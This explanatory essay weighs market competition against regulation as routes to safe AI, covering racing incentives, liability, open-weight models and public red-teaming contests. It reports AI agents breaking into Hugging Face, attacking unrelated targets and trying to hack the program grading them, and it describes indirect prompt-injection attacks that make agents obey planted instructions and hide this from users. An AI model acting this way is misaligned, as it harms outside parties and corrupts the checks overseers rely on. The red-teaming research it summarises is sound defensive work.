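# Competition versus regulation as a route to safe AI

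## What safety, competition and regulation mean here

The dispute over competition and regulation in artificial intelligence (AI) is about how to keep the most capable AI systems from doing serious harm. One camp thinks AI will be safest if developers compete freely and let outsiders examine their work. The other wants rules that bind every developer, because it thinks competition pushes companies to take less care than they would like. The dispute intensified in the summer of 2026, when it came out that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had hacked outside firms. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged his competitors to slow down work on the most advanced models, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports.

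People in this debate often misunderstand each other because "safety", "competition" and "regulation" each have several meanings. A claim can be true of one kind of safety and false of another.

### Who bears the harm

In November 2022 a Mr Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket at the standard price and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled this out, and the airline refused to pay. In 2024 a Canadian small-claims tribunal awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, *AI chatbots and corporate liability*). This was a failure of product safety, meaning protection from harms to the buyer or user. Air Canada had a strong reason to fix its chatbot, because Mr Moffatt discovered the error when he applied for the discount and could then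 complain and choose another airline next time.

External risk is the risk of harm that falls mostly on people outside the sale of an AI product, up to and including catastrophe. Suppose someone subscribes to a coding model and uses it to find a way into a hospital's computer network. The subscriber gets what he paid for and the developer gets its fee, but the hospital bears the loss. It took no part in the sale and may never have bought an AI product, so it may have no supplier to switch away from.

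The two kinds of safety can conflict within one product. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup that a technology blog compiled from vendors' pages, describes two versions of a single Anthropic model. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, but Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it has verified and to some business customers through a security product. There are two versions because defenders and attackers want the same skill, which is finding holes in software. Anthropic also advertised that Fable 5.2 blocks legitimate requests about 55% less often than its predecessor. The safeguards may well have become more accurate without protecting less. But ordinary customers see only the false alarms and not the attacks that a safeguard stopped, so they are poor judges of how strong the safeguards should be.

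Some external risk arises before a model has any customers. Developers train models, test them and use them internally, often with access to tools and networks, for weeks or months before release. One of the hacks that came to light in the summer of 2026 was a break-in at Hugging Face, an open-source software platform, by OpenAI's own agents. California sued OpenAI over it in November, according to WGCU. A buyer comparing products could hardly have noticed this break-in early enough, because the agents were OpenAI's and not a customer's. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems would build their own successors with little or no human work. Buyers would have little chance of noticing that in time either, because it would happen inside a company before the public saw the result.

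### What the companies compete for

The familiar kind of competition is for customers. Between 9 and 18 November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models. Anthropic cut the price of its top model from $10 to $8 per million tokens of input (a token is a fragment of a word) and from $50 to $40 for output. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, according to TecAdmin's listing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better professional work, coding and computer use at lower cost. Companies competing for customers have a motive to avoid failures like Air Canada's, since a customer harmed by one can leave.

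Developers also compete to be first to a milestone, such as a system that can do AI research by itself or one that outperforms people at most intellectual work. If they believe that most of the reward goes to whoever arrives first, a month of extra testing can look ruinous even when it would make the product better. The US and Chinese governments compete too, since both treat leadership in AI as a strategic aim. This kind of competition is the most likely to lead to racing, which means developing faster, or with less care, than a developer would choose if its rivals held back too. The opposite is pacing, which means deliberately slowing work on capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

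Competition can also be between ideas. Researchers publish rival methods of making models safe and try to break each other's. Much of this is red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. This kind of competition depends more on openness than on a market. A single state-owned laboratory could publish all its methods and invite attacks on them, while ten companies in a price war could keep everything secret. So the fact that science advances through open criticism is not by itself a reason for companies to race each other.

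### The market in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also build frontier models in the United States. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

The lead in AI capabilities changes often. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines more than 50 tests into one Capabilities Index and records which model ranks highest at each date. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. This count somewhat overstates the turnover, because Epoch treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of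 error, and counts models rather than companies. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then its o1 led for 98, which counts as a change of leader even though OpenAI stayed ahead for over six months. Even on a stricter count, though, no developer could assume that it would keep its position if it paused for half a year.

Followers are also close behind the leaders. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it once it is released. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. The four-month figure treats an open model as level when the closed model's lead is too small to be statistically clear. If the open model must score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Epoch suspects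 that the true lag is longer than six months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their strongest systems.

The gap between countries is wider. According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. These lags can change. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its models' capabilities by training on their answers. If followers depend on leaders in this way, they may slow down when the leaders do.

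The money involved in AI has also grown. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion from the public. According to figures in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day, counting only outstanding shares, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue. Some headlines reported $2 trillion, a figure from the first hours of trading. OpenAI's revenue is less certain. An unnamed source put it at $50 billion a year in October, and the company declined to comment.

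A private sale of shares brought Anthropic another $26 billion, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) names Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers. Google also supplies Anthropic with computing power, so it is a rival, a supplier and a shareholder rather than the fully independent competitor that textbooks describe.

The Korea Times reports that Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate, so the company needs to keep growing fast. Amodei promised at the opening bell to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and the computing contracts give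 some idea of what keeping that promise might cost.

### Why careful companies may still cut corners

An externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction creates for people who took no part in it, such as the hospital's loss. *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, a 2024 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, warns that without uniform, enforceable standards, some companies will cut corners for profit while the rest of society bears the cost.

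A collective-action problem arises when each member of a group gains by doing what leaves the whole group worse off. An example with invented numbers illustrates both this problem and harm to outsiders. Two developers, A and B, share a market worth 10. If both take care, they get 5 each. If only one cuts back on care, it ships sooner and takes 8, leaving 2 for the other. Cutting back also creates a chance of an accident. For each company that does so, the expected cost of accidents is 2 to itself, 2 to its rival, because frightened customers leave both, and 10 to outsiders.

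| | B takes care | B cuts care |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A gets 5, B gets 5; outsiders lose 0 | A gets 0, B gets 6; outsiders lose 10 |
| **A cuts care** | A gets 6, B gets 0; outsiders lose 10 | A gets 1, B gets 1; outsiders lose 20 |

If B takes care, A earns 6 by cutting and 5 by taking care. If B cuts, A earns 1 by cutting and 0 by taking care. A earns more by cutting in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both cut and earn 1 each when they could have earned 5 each by taking care. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though both companies prefer mutual care and would welcome a rule that required it.

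Neither company considers the outsiders' loss of 20, and resolving the dilemma between the companies does not necessarily change that. Suppose care were expensive, costing each company 5. Each would then earn nothing if both took care and 1 if both were careless. Two companies that trusted each other completely would agree to cut care, and so would a monopolist who owned both. A pact among developers protects the public only to the extent that the developers' own losses give them reason to take care.

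Much of the dispute is about the 8, the share of the 10 that a company wins if it alone cuts care. If customers punish carelessness and that share falls to 6, the company nets 4 after its own accident costs, when care would have earned it 5. Care is then the better choice whatever the rival does. At 7, the two choices are equal. People who trust competition are in effect betting that the true figure is below 7. Their opponents think it is higher, at least for external risk, which customers hardly feel, and for milestones, where the first to arrive may take all 10. Formal models of AI races add more rivals, uncertainty and repeated play, any of which can change the answer.

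Companies that see the problem might agree among themselves to be careful, but antitrust law limits the agreements competitors can make. Brookings wants American authorities to declare that cooperation on safety is lawful, as they did in 2014 for sharing information about cyberthreats, provided that it does not affect "prices, output, or competitive intensity". Sharing test results would meet that condition, but an agreement to delay new models probably would not, because delay restricts output.

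### Four kinds of regulation

Disclosure duties require a company to tell the public or an authority what it knows. Securities law already imposes such duties to inform investors. Anthropic's prospectus has dozens of pages on risks, including the risk that people could lose control of AI, according to WGCU. Disclosure helps those who can act on it, such as investors who can sell their shares, but a hospital can do little with the same warning.

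Mandatory testing requires the developer's staff or an outsider to check a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. It is only as useful as the tests themselves, and a bad result need not stop a release unless the law attaches a consequence to it. A licensing requirement or a power to block provides that consequence, because the authority can refuse to let the company proceed. This is the most direct way to stop a company willing to risk other people's safety, but it is also where the authority's own errors and delays do the most harm. A licence that covers only release would not cover training or internal use.

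Liability makes a company pay for harm after it occurs. It rests on the duty of care, a centuries-old principle of English common law that obliges a provider to anticipate and reduce the harm its product may do. Air Canada tried to escape liability by suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it, as Durman and colleagues report. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for answers that their chatbots invented. In the example above, if only one company cut care and it had to cover the outsiders' loss of 10, it would end at minus 4 and have reason to reconsider. But the victim has to trace the harm to a particular model, and the company has to be able to pay. Both conditions are easy to meet when the loss is an air fare, but the damage from a catastrophe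 could exceed the worth of any company.

The European Union and some American states already have AI laws that use one or more of these tools. A binding rule applies by law to every covered developer and carries penalties, while a voluntary commitment is a promise that no authority can enforce. Brookings finds that voluntary safety codes are only as good as their weakest participant and that nobody enforces them. In the example, too, a company that keeps its promise while its rival cuts care ends with 0. If breaches were always caught, a fine of more than 1 would make care the better choice for both companies. If the authority catches only one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 4. The authority cannot fine a developer outside its jurisdiction, which is why it matters so much to both camps how far Chinese and open-weight models lag behind.

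## The case that market competition makes AI safer

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June 2023, is the best-known statement of this case. Shin reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (2023) that he wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington. The essay disputes five common fears about AI, including lost jobs and deeper inequality, and according to Fortune (2023) it predicts that AI will protect people from harms such as the climate crisis. According to The a16z Show's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast from his firm, Andreessen believes that open markets rather than regulation should shape AI and that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced.

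The second claim supports much of the first, because if catastrophe is not a real prospect, most of the remaining harm is the kind buyers notice, and markets are good at punishing that. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that Andreessen called the alarm a "moral panic" spread by sincere "Baptists" and exploited by "Bootleggers" who stand to gain from it.

In 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people worried about AI to make predictions that someone could invest on (Yglesias, 2026, *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*). The reasoning is that anyone who foresees a disaster that others have missed should be able to profit from it. Yglesias replies that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off. That optimism is compatible with their worry, because AI companies could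 earn a great deal right up to a catastrophe. An investor who had bet on the catastrophe might also have trouble collecting. High share prices are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

Other defenders of competition accept that AI could be dangerous and argue that rivalry reduces the danger.

### Buyers who can leave

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar writing for the Civitas Institute, argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (2026) that a large company choosing between two equally capable models would prefer the one that was demonstrably safer, and that its insurers and board would press it to. He suggests that business leaders may already be slower to adopt Grok, SpaceXAI's model, than some versions of ChatGPT for this reason. Losing sales this way gives a laboratory a motive to fix its model without an official having to tell it what to fix.

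Frazier sets two conditions. Buyers must know how risky each model is, and they must have a real choice of models that differ in safety, ability and price. He thinks buyers are becoming better informed, partly because a Californian law, SB 53, makes laboratories disclose some safety information. His market therefore relies on a legal duty to disclose. He admits that buyers have far too little choice, since OpenAI has about 60% of the consumer business. To create more competition, he wants governments to open up their datasets, pay for public computing clusters and support shared research on the model of Sematech, the American chip industry's consortium. These measures would require much more state involvement than leaving companies alone.

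Frazier's main historical example is Western Union, which bought up its competitors and came to dominate the American telegraph. In 1883 a critic compared its price of 38 cents for ten words with England's 25 cents for twenty, which made Western Union about three times as expensive per word. Frazier blames the lack of competition for the high prices and for a badly maintained network. But the English service had no competition either, because the Post Office had run Britain's inland telegraphs as a state monopoly since 1870. The example shows a dominant company neglecting its customers, but it provides little evidence about whether competition would have protected people who weren't customers.

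With AI too, buyer pressure encourages product safety, but it reduces risks to outsiders only where the buyer has some reason to care about them. A company might avoid a model that could involve it in a scandal or a lawsuit. But a criminal trying to break into a hospital's network would choose the model with the weakest safeguards, and its developer would profit from the sale.

### Safety as part of the product

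Much safety work also makes a model more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Developers use this method both to make models follow instructions and to make them refuse to help with misconduct.

The spread of agents has enlarged this overlap between what customers want and what keeps others safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. A company that pays for an agent to repair its software does not want one that tampers with the tests instead. A developer that trains that habit out of its agents protects outsiders and has a better product to sell.

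Safety and buyers' interests stop overlapping when a safeguard makes a model less useful to the buyer. Researchers call the usefulness that a model loses through safety training the alignment tax. For example, a model that refuses to look for security flaws in software may protect hospitals, but it is less useful to an honest security engineer. Competition has the benefit of encouraging developers to find methods with a lower tax, but it also encourages them to drop any safeguard whose tax they cannot reduce.

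### Many suppliers

If every hospital in a country relied on one model, a single flaw could disrupt them all at once. With five equal suppliers, a flaw in one model would affect about a fifth of them. But developers who train on similar data with similar methods may produce models with the same weakness, and then five suppliers offer little more protection than one.

Defenders of competition worry at least as much about who controls AI. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) attributes America's survival to its checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents, and argues for building the same dispersal of power into AI from the start. It argues that a centralised path is unlikely to lead to a decentralised future, comparing the attempt to bloody revolutions that end in authoritarian rule. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) warns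 of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do the most advanced research only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories. He considers this a danger to safety as well as innovation. Fewer outsiders would be able to discover a laboratory's mistakes.

Ben Horowitz, who founded the firm Andreessen Horowitz with Andreessen, holds similar views. In the podcast episode *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he defends open-source models as critical for security and competition and considers what would happen if a few laboratories came to dominate. He argues in Metatrends' *The Future Cannot Be Paused* that nobody can pause AI. If he is right, restrictions would change who builds AI but not whether it gets built. The two founders have said that a meeting at the Biden White House dismayed them because they heard of plans to classify AI research, as the government had reportedly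 classified parts of physics. An interviewer raised this account with Horowitz in AWG's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). Both men have a financial interest in the outcome, since their firm invests in young companies that would suffer if the state favoured a few large ones.

In the autumn of 2026, some critics worried that proposals to slow AI development would entrench the leading companies. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that a slowdown agreed between OpenAI and Anthropic would freeze the market with those two in front. It argues that open competition would be better, with the authorities using their existing powers to hold each company accountable for its actions. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller laboratory Cohere, also objects to a few dominant companies writing the rules for everyone, according to Hindustan Times'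 *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

Having many suppliers limits damage that is proportional to a supplier's share of the market, such as an outage, but it increases the risk of harms that a single failure anywhere can cause. Suppose each developer independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. With five developers, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, and with ten it is 18.3%. These figures are invented, and the conclusion would change if competition made each developer much more careful. With five developers, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.4% to bring the total back to 2%.

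Frazier accepts in general terms that having more leading laboratories may make the worst outcomes more likely, including loss of control and the theft of models. He answers that concentration is certain to do harm, through stagnation and capture by industry, whereas the harms of a new technology are only potential. But this comparison leaves out how large the harms are and whether they can be reversed. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 is worse than a certain loss of 1, and a stagnant industry can recover in a way that the victims of a catastrophe may not. His argument is much stronger for people who think the chance of catastrophe is tiny, which is why Andreessen's dismissal of existential risk matters so much to the case as a whole.

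### Finding faults while they are small

Developers can also learn by releasing a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, an approach that OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Users find faults that the developer's own tests missed, and the developer corrects them before building a stronger model in which the same faults could do more damage. Meanwhile schools, banks and governments get used to the technology in stages. If a laboratory worked in secret for five years and then released one vastly stronger system, users would have no chance to find faults in earlier models, and institutions would have no chance to adapt gradually.

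Competition helps because it discourages developers from holding back finished models. Epoch AI found that a new model takes the lead about every seven weeks, and at that pace each release tends to be a modest step beyond what the public already has.

Experience with real systems seems hard to replace. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about agents' risks would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. On this view, developers had to build fairly capable systems before they could learn how to make them safe.

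The method works only if faults show up early and developers can repair them faster than models improve. Competition speeds up releases, but not necessarily repairs. If the damage a fault could do doubles every four months and engineers need a year to understand and fix it, the potential damage will have grown eightfold before the fix is ready.

The Hugging Face break-in revealed a serious fault while hurting nobody and doing little economic damage, much as the argument predicts. But the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests, so gradual release did not expose the fault. Amodei also fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He concludes that developers should slow down and use the time to study what they have found.

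### The race to the top

In Anthropic's version of the case, competition makes AI safer mainly through a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices push its rivals to match them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, distinguishes this from racing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He describes several ways one company can influence the rest. Others can copy the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented staff, which gives other companies a reason to adopt similar practices. And when it publishes detailed risk analyses, the public can oversee the whole industry better.

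Amodei's most concrete evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and many told the company that some responsible practice had attracted them. When these candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. Once a few have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He compares this effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to direct it.

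This mechanism can discourage harms that buyers ignore. The hospital in the earlier example has no say in the sale of a coding model, but an engineer may refuse to work for a company that endangers hospitals. Because skilled researchers are scarce, their concern for outsiders can make it harder for a careless company to hire. But the mechanism is only as strong as that concern, and researchers may care more about pay, computing power or the chance to work on the best model. A company can also show interest in a practice without adopting it. Amodei names neither the practices nor the rivals in his account, and he obviously stands to benefit if it is true.

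One recent case fits his description better than most. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. OpenAI then made the same commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz praised both promises in his newsletter thezvi in December 2026, but found that neither company was yet giving evaluators the full access it had promised.

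Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Anthropic's strategy also speeds up its rivals. To lead the race to the top, Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its rivals copy its safeguards, but they also respond to its progress by moving faster. That might be acceptable if the safeguards were adequate. Mowshowitz thinks even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate", so the improvements in safety would not justify faster progress towards a dangerous system.

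Amodei acknowledges that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He adds in a note that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. Mowshowitz counters that Anthropic could then give up some of its lead and keep part of its influence. Their disagreement depends mainly on how much influence it would lose, and neither offers a measurement.

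Mowshowitz likes the hiring story but doubts that candidates always mean what they say. People who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may praise a safety practice that had little to do with their choice of employer. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good, and a sound safeguard still works if a rival adopts it because of a misunderstanding. The danger is that companies copy the practices that are fashionable to praise, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

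Amodei does not think the race to the top is enough. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and in his second essay he proposes legislation that would require audits and embedded evaluators and limit the pace of development. He and Andreessen both expect benefits from competition, but they disagree about whether it can make AI safe without binding rules.

### A model of companies competing on safety

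*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out when competition makes companies spend more on safety. In its model, one provider sells access to a language model to two or more client firms, which use it to serve their own customers. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with chatbots, so Air Canada would count as a client. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the client suffers a damaged reputation or a penalty. In the main version of the model, the provider bears none of this harm directly.

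The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each client then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides how much to spend on further safety training, and finally chooses how much to sell. Prices settle at the level where customers buy everything on offer.

Before any fee, a client's cost per unit is c = a + b/Nᵝ, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and N is the amount of safety data used to train the client's model. The term b/Nᵝ is the extra cost of accidents that better training would have prevented, and β sets how quickly data reduces it. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the extra cost. N combines the client's own data with the provider's, but the provider's data is given less weight because it fits the client's business less closely.

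With two clients, A and B, the amount that A sells to each consumer is

q_A = (2 − γ − 2c_A + γc_B) / (4 − γ²)

In this formula, the unit costs c_A and c_B include the provider's fee. The substitutability γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means customers see the two services as more alike. A's profit per consumer, before safety costs, is q_A squared.

With γ = 0.5 and a unit cost of 0.4 for each firm, the top of the formula is 2 − 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.9 and the bottom is 3.75, so each firm sells 0.24 and earns 0.0576. If A reduces its cost to 0.3 through safety work while B does nothing, A's sales rise to 0.2933 and its profit to about 0.0860. B's sales drop to 0.2267 and its profit to about 0.0514. A gains 0.0284, but the two firms together gain only 0.0222, because A took part of its gain from B.

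Because of that difference, competing firms invest more than they would if they decided together. The table shows each firm's profit after paying for the safety work, assuming it costs 0.025 per consumer.

| | B does not invest | B invests |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not invest** | A gets 0.0576, B gets 0.0576 | A gets 0.0514, B gets 0.0610 |
| **A invests** | A gets 0.0610, B gets 0.0514 | A gets 0.0534, B gets 0.0534 |

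Each firm earns more by investing in safety, whatever the other does. Both therefore invest and end up earning 0.0534, less than they earned at the start. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between two careless developers, except that here rivalry makes the firms take more care than is in their joint interest. A cartel would have agreed to skip the safety work. Customers gain because the price falls from 0.64 to 0.58.

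Even so, two competitors spend less than would be best for firms and customers together. If the work cost 0.03, A would not do it alone, because it would gain only 0.0284. Yet the total benefit would be about 0.0378, made up of 0.0222 for the industry and 0.0156 for customers through lower prices. At this level of substitutability, competition pushes spending above the best level for the whole market only when there are at least eight clients. But adding competitors does not simply add safety, because each of the eight spends less than it would as one of two. With more rivals, each firm sells less and so gains less from lower costs.

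The provider has weaker incentives to invest in safety. It profits from safety only by charging higher fees, and bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the clients. If it captures half the benefit, it will reject a safety project that costs 6 and is worth 10 to the clients, because it would receive only 5. The clients would gain by jointly paying for the project, but each bargains separately. Extra spending by the provider may not make the final product safer, because clients respond by spending less themselves. Safety improves only once the provider does more than the clients would have arranged. A legal minimum can raise spending in this model, as long as enforcement is perfect and the standard isn't so strict that the provider leaves the market.

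Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and deals only with smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Safety spending rises when the AI provider's clients compete with each other, so the result applies to competition among airlines such as Air Canada rather than among developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model with the opposite result for developers racing to be first to human-level AI. As more firms enter, each devotes more of its resources to speed and less to safety.

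## The case for open models and public testing, and how it has held up

Some people trust neither the large AI companies nor regulators to find out what is wrong with AI systems. They think thousands of outside researchers, hobbyists and rival engineers will find and fix more faults than any company or government office could. These outsiders can download an open-weight model and study or alter it, or they can use a closed model through its ordinary interface and report how they made it fail. Advocates often call both of these "openness", but only publishing the weights puts a model permanently beyond its developer's control.

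### Many eyes

The argument comes from open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a late-1990s essay by the programmer Eric Raymond, describes how volunteers built the Linux operating system. Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that with enough people reading the code, every fault will be obvious to somebody.

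In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, applied this to AI in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay released with the company's Llama 3.1 model. He argued that open models should be safer than closed ones because many more people could scrutinise them, as had happened with open-source software.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had gathered support for a similar view in the autumn of 2023 with its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which has 1,821 signatures. The signatories accept that people can abuse open models, but they argue that people can abuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny has repeatedly made technology safer. They call openness "an antidote, not a poison". They also admit that they disagree about how developers should release open models, so they agree more on outside scrutiny than on publishing weights. In March 2024 Mozilla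 (2024) joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, in urging the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models.

One of the signatories was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. That autumn he warned that if campaigns against open research succeeded, a few companies would control AI, which he considered a catastrophe.

By August 2026 Zuckerberg was making that argument too. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he repeats that open-source systems are more secure because more people can find their weaknesses. He argues that a person with the only superintelligent cybersecurity system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use theirs to repair every system. He thinks it would be most dangerous for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

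The thought experiment assumes that defenders can act as fast as attackers. A hospital has to close every important hole in its network, because an intruder needs only one. Even if an AI system finds the holes in minutes, a small IT department may need weeks to install the fixes without interrupting care. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects more broadly that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power, even though people may be losing control of the systems themselves. His answer is that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so by the time billions of people are using and scrutinising them, developers will have aligned them with their users' interests. That may be true of faults that users can notice, but users would still trust an agent that served them well at a stranger's expense.

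Meta has been more cautious in releasing models than its philosophy suggests. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In August 2026 he promised to "resume" releasing some open models. The first, Muse Glimmer, is much smaller than the leading models and can run on a single graphics card, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta also said that it would publish the weights of a version of its larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks and that its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases.

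### Where the comparison with software fails

Public scrutiny does not always work quickly, even for software. A flaw called Heartbleed in the open-source encryption library OpenSSL left passwords on many web servers open to theft for about two years before researchers reported it in April 2014. Few people had read the faulty code, although it was public. But once researchers found the flaw, the project published a corrected version that administrators could install in place of the old one.

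Such a repair is harder to make in an AI model. Programmers can read source code to find a fault, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way. Many developers of open-weight models also keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot trace a fault to its origin. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines, but developers usually have to train a model further to correct its behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that a remedy for one failure can make another worse.

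The comparison fails most seriously when a fix has to be distributed. People who run a faulty program usually want the new version because the fault endangers them. The same is true of a company whose open-weight agent can be manipulated by malicious emails. But a criminal who wants help breaking into a hospital will keep the old version because its fault is useful to him. The developer of an open model cannot make him switch or recall his copy, while the developer of a closed model can replace it for every user at once.

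The software analogy therefore suits product safety better than external risk. Zuckerberg runs into this difficulty over biological weapons, where he admits that there are few precedents for judging the danger. He says that if harmful examples emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could adjust a service on its own computers within hours, but it could not adjust weights that people had already downloaded. Elsewhere Zuckerberg has said that governments and other institutions should coordinate the deployment of advanced models to deal with biological risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*.

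### Paying strangers to break models

Outsiders can find faults in closed models too, and public red-teaming contests provide the best figures on how many they find. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran what was then the largest such contest for AI agents with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Contestants tried to make agents with simulated tools break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Automated judges gave quick verdicts, and government experts could review appeals. The organisers describe the contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

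A follow-up in late 2025 concentrated on indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email, web page or file and the agent obeys them instead of its user. To succeed, a contestant generally also had to keep the agent from giving its user any sign of what it had done. The table compares the two contests, with figures from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) and from Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

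| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | about 3.4 | about 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The contests used different rules, models and scenarios, so their similar success rates do not show that models failed to improve. The organisers of the first contest also report a 12.7% success rate, but that is per session, and a session can contain many attempts.

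Contestants beat every model in both contests. In the follow-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant: 0.5% of attacks on it succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attacks succeeded, with at least one success in all 37 scenarios. Real attackers would probably succeed less often, because contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to provoke. But an agent at work may read thousands of outside messages a day, so even a low success rate matters.

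The organisers paid less than $3 in prizes per success in the first contest and less than $5 in the second. A company paying testers by the hour would struggle to match that, although many successes were variations on one another. Dziemian and colleagues think a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the size of the crowd may not have been the most important factor. The advantage of a public contest may be that it attracts a few exceptional attackers whom no company would have known to hire.

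For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the follow-up and showed no sign of running out. In software, programmers fix bugs as people report them, so the remaining ones should become harder to find. The contest only partly tests whether this happens with AI, since its purpose was to attack the models rather than repair them. The organisers also removed only exact duplicates, so a contestant could reword one good idea and score again.

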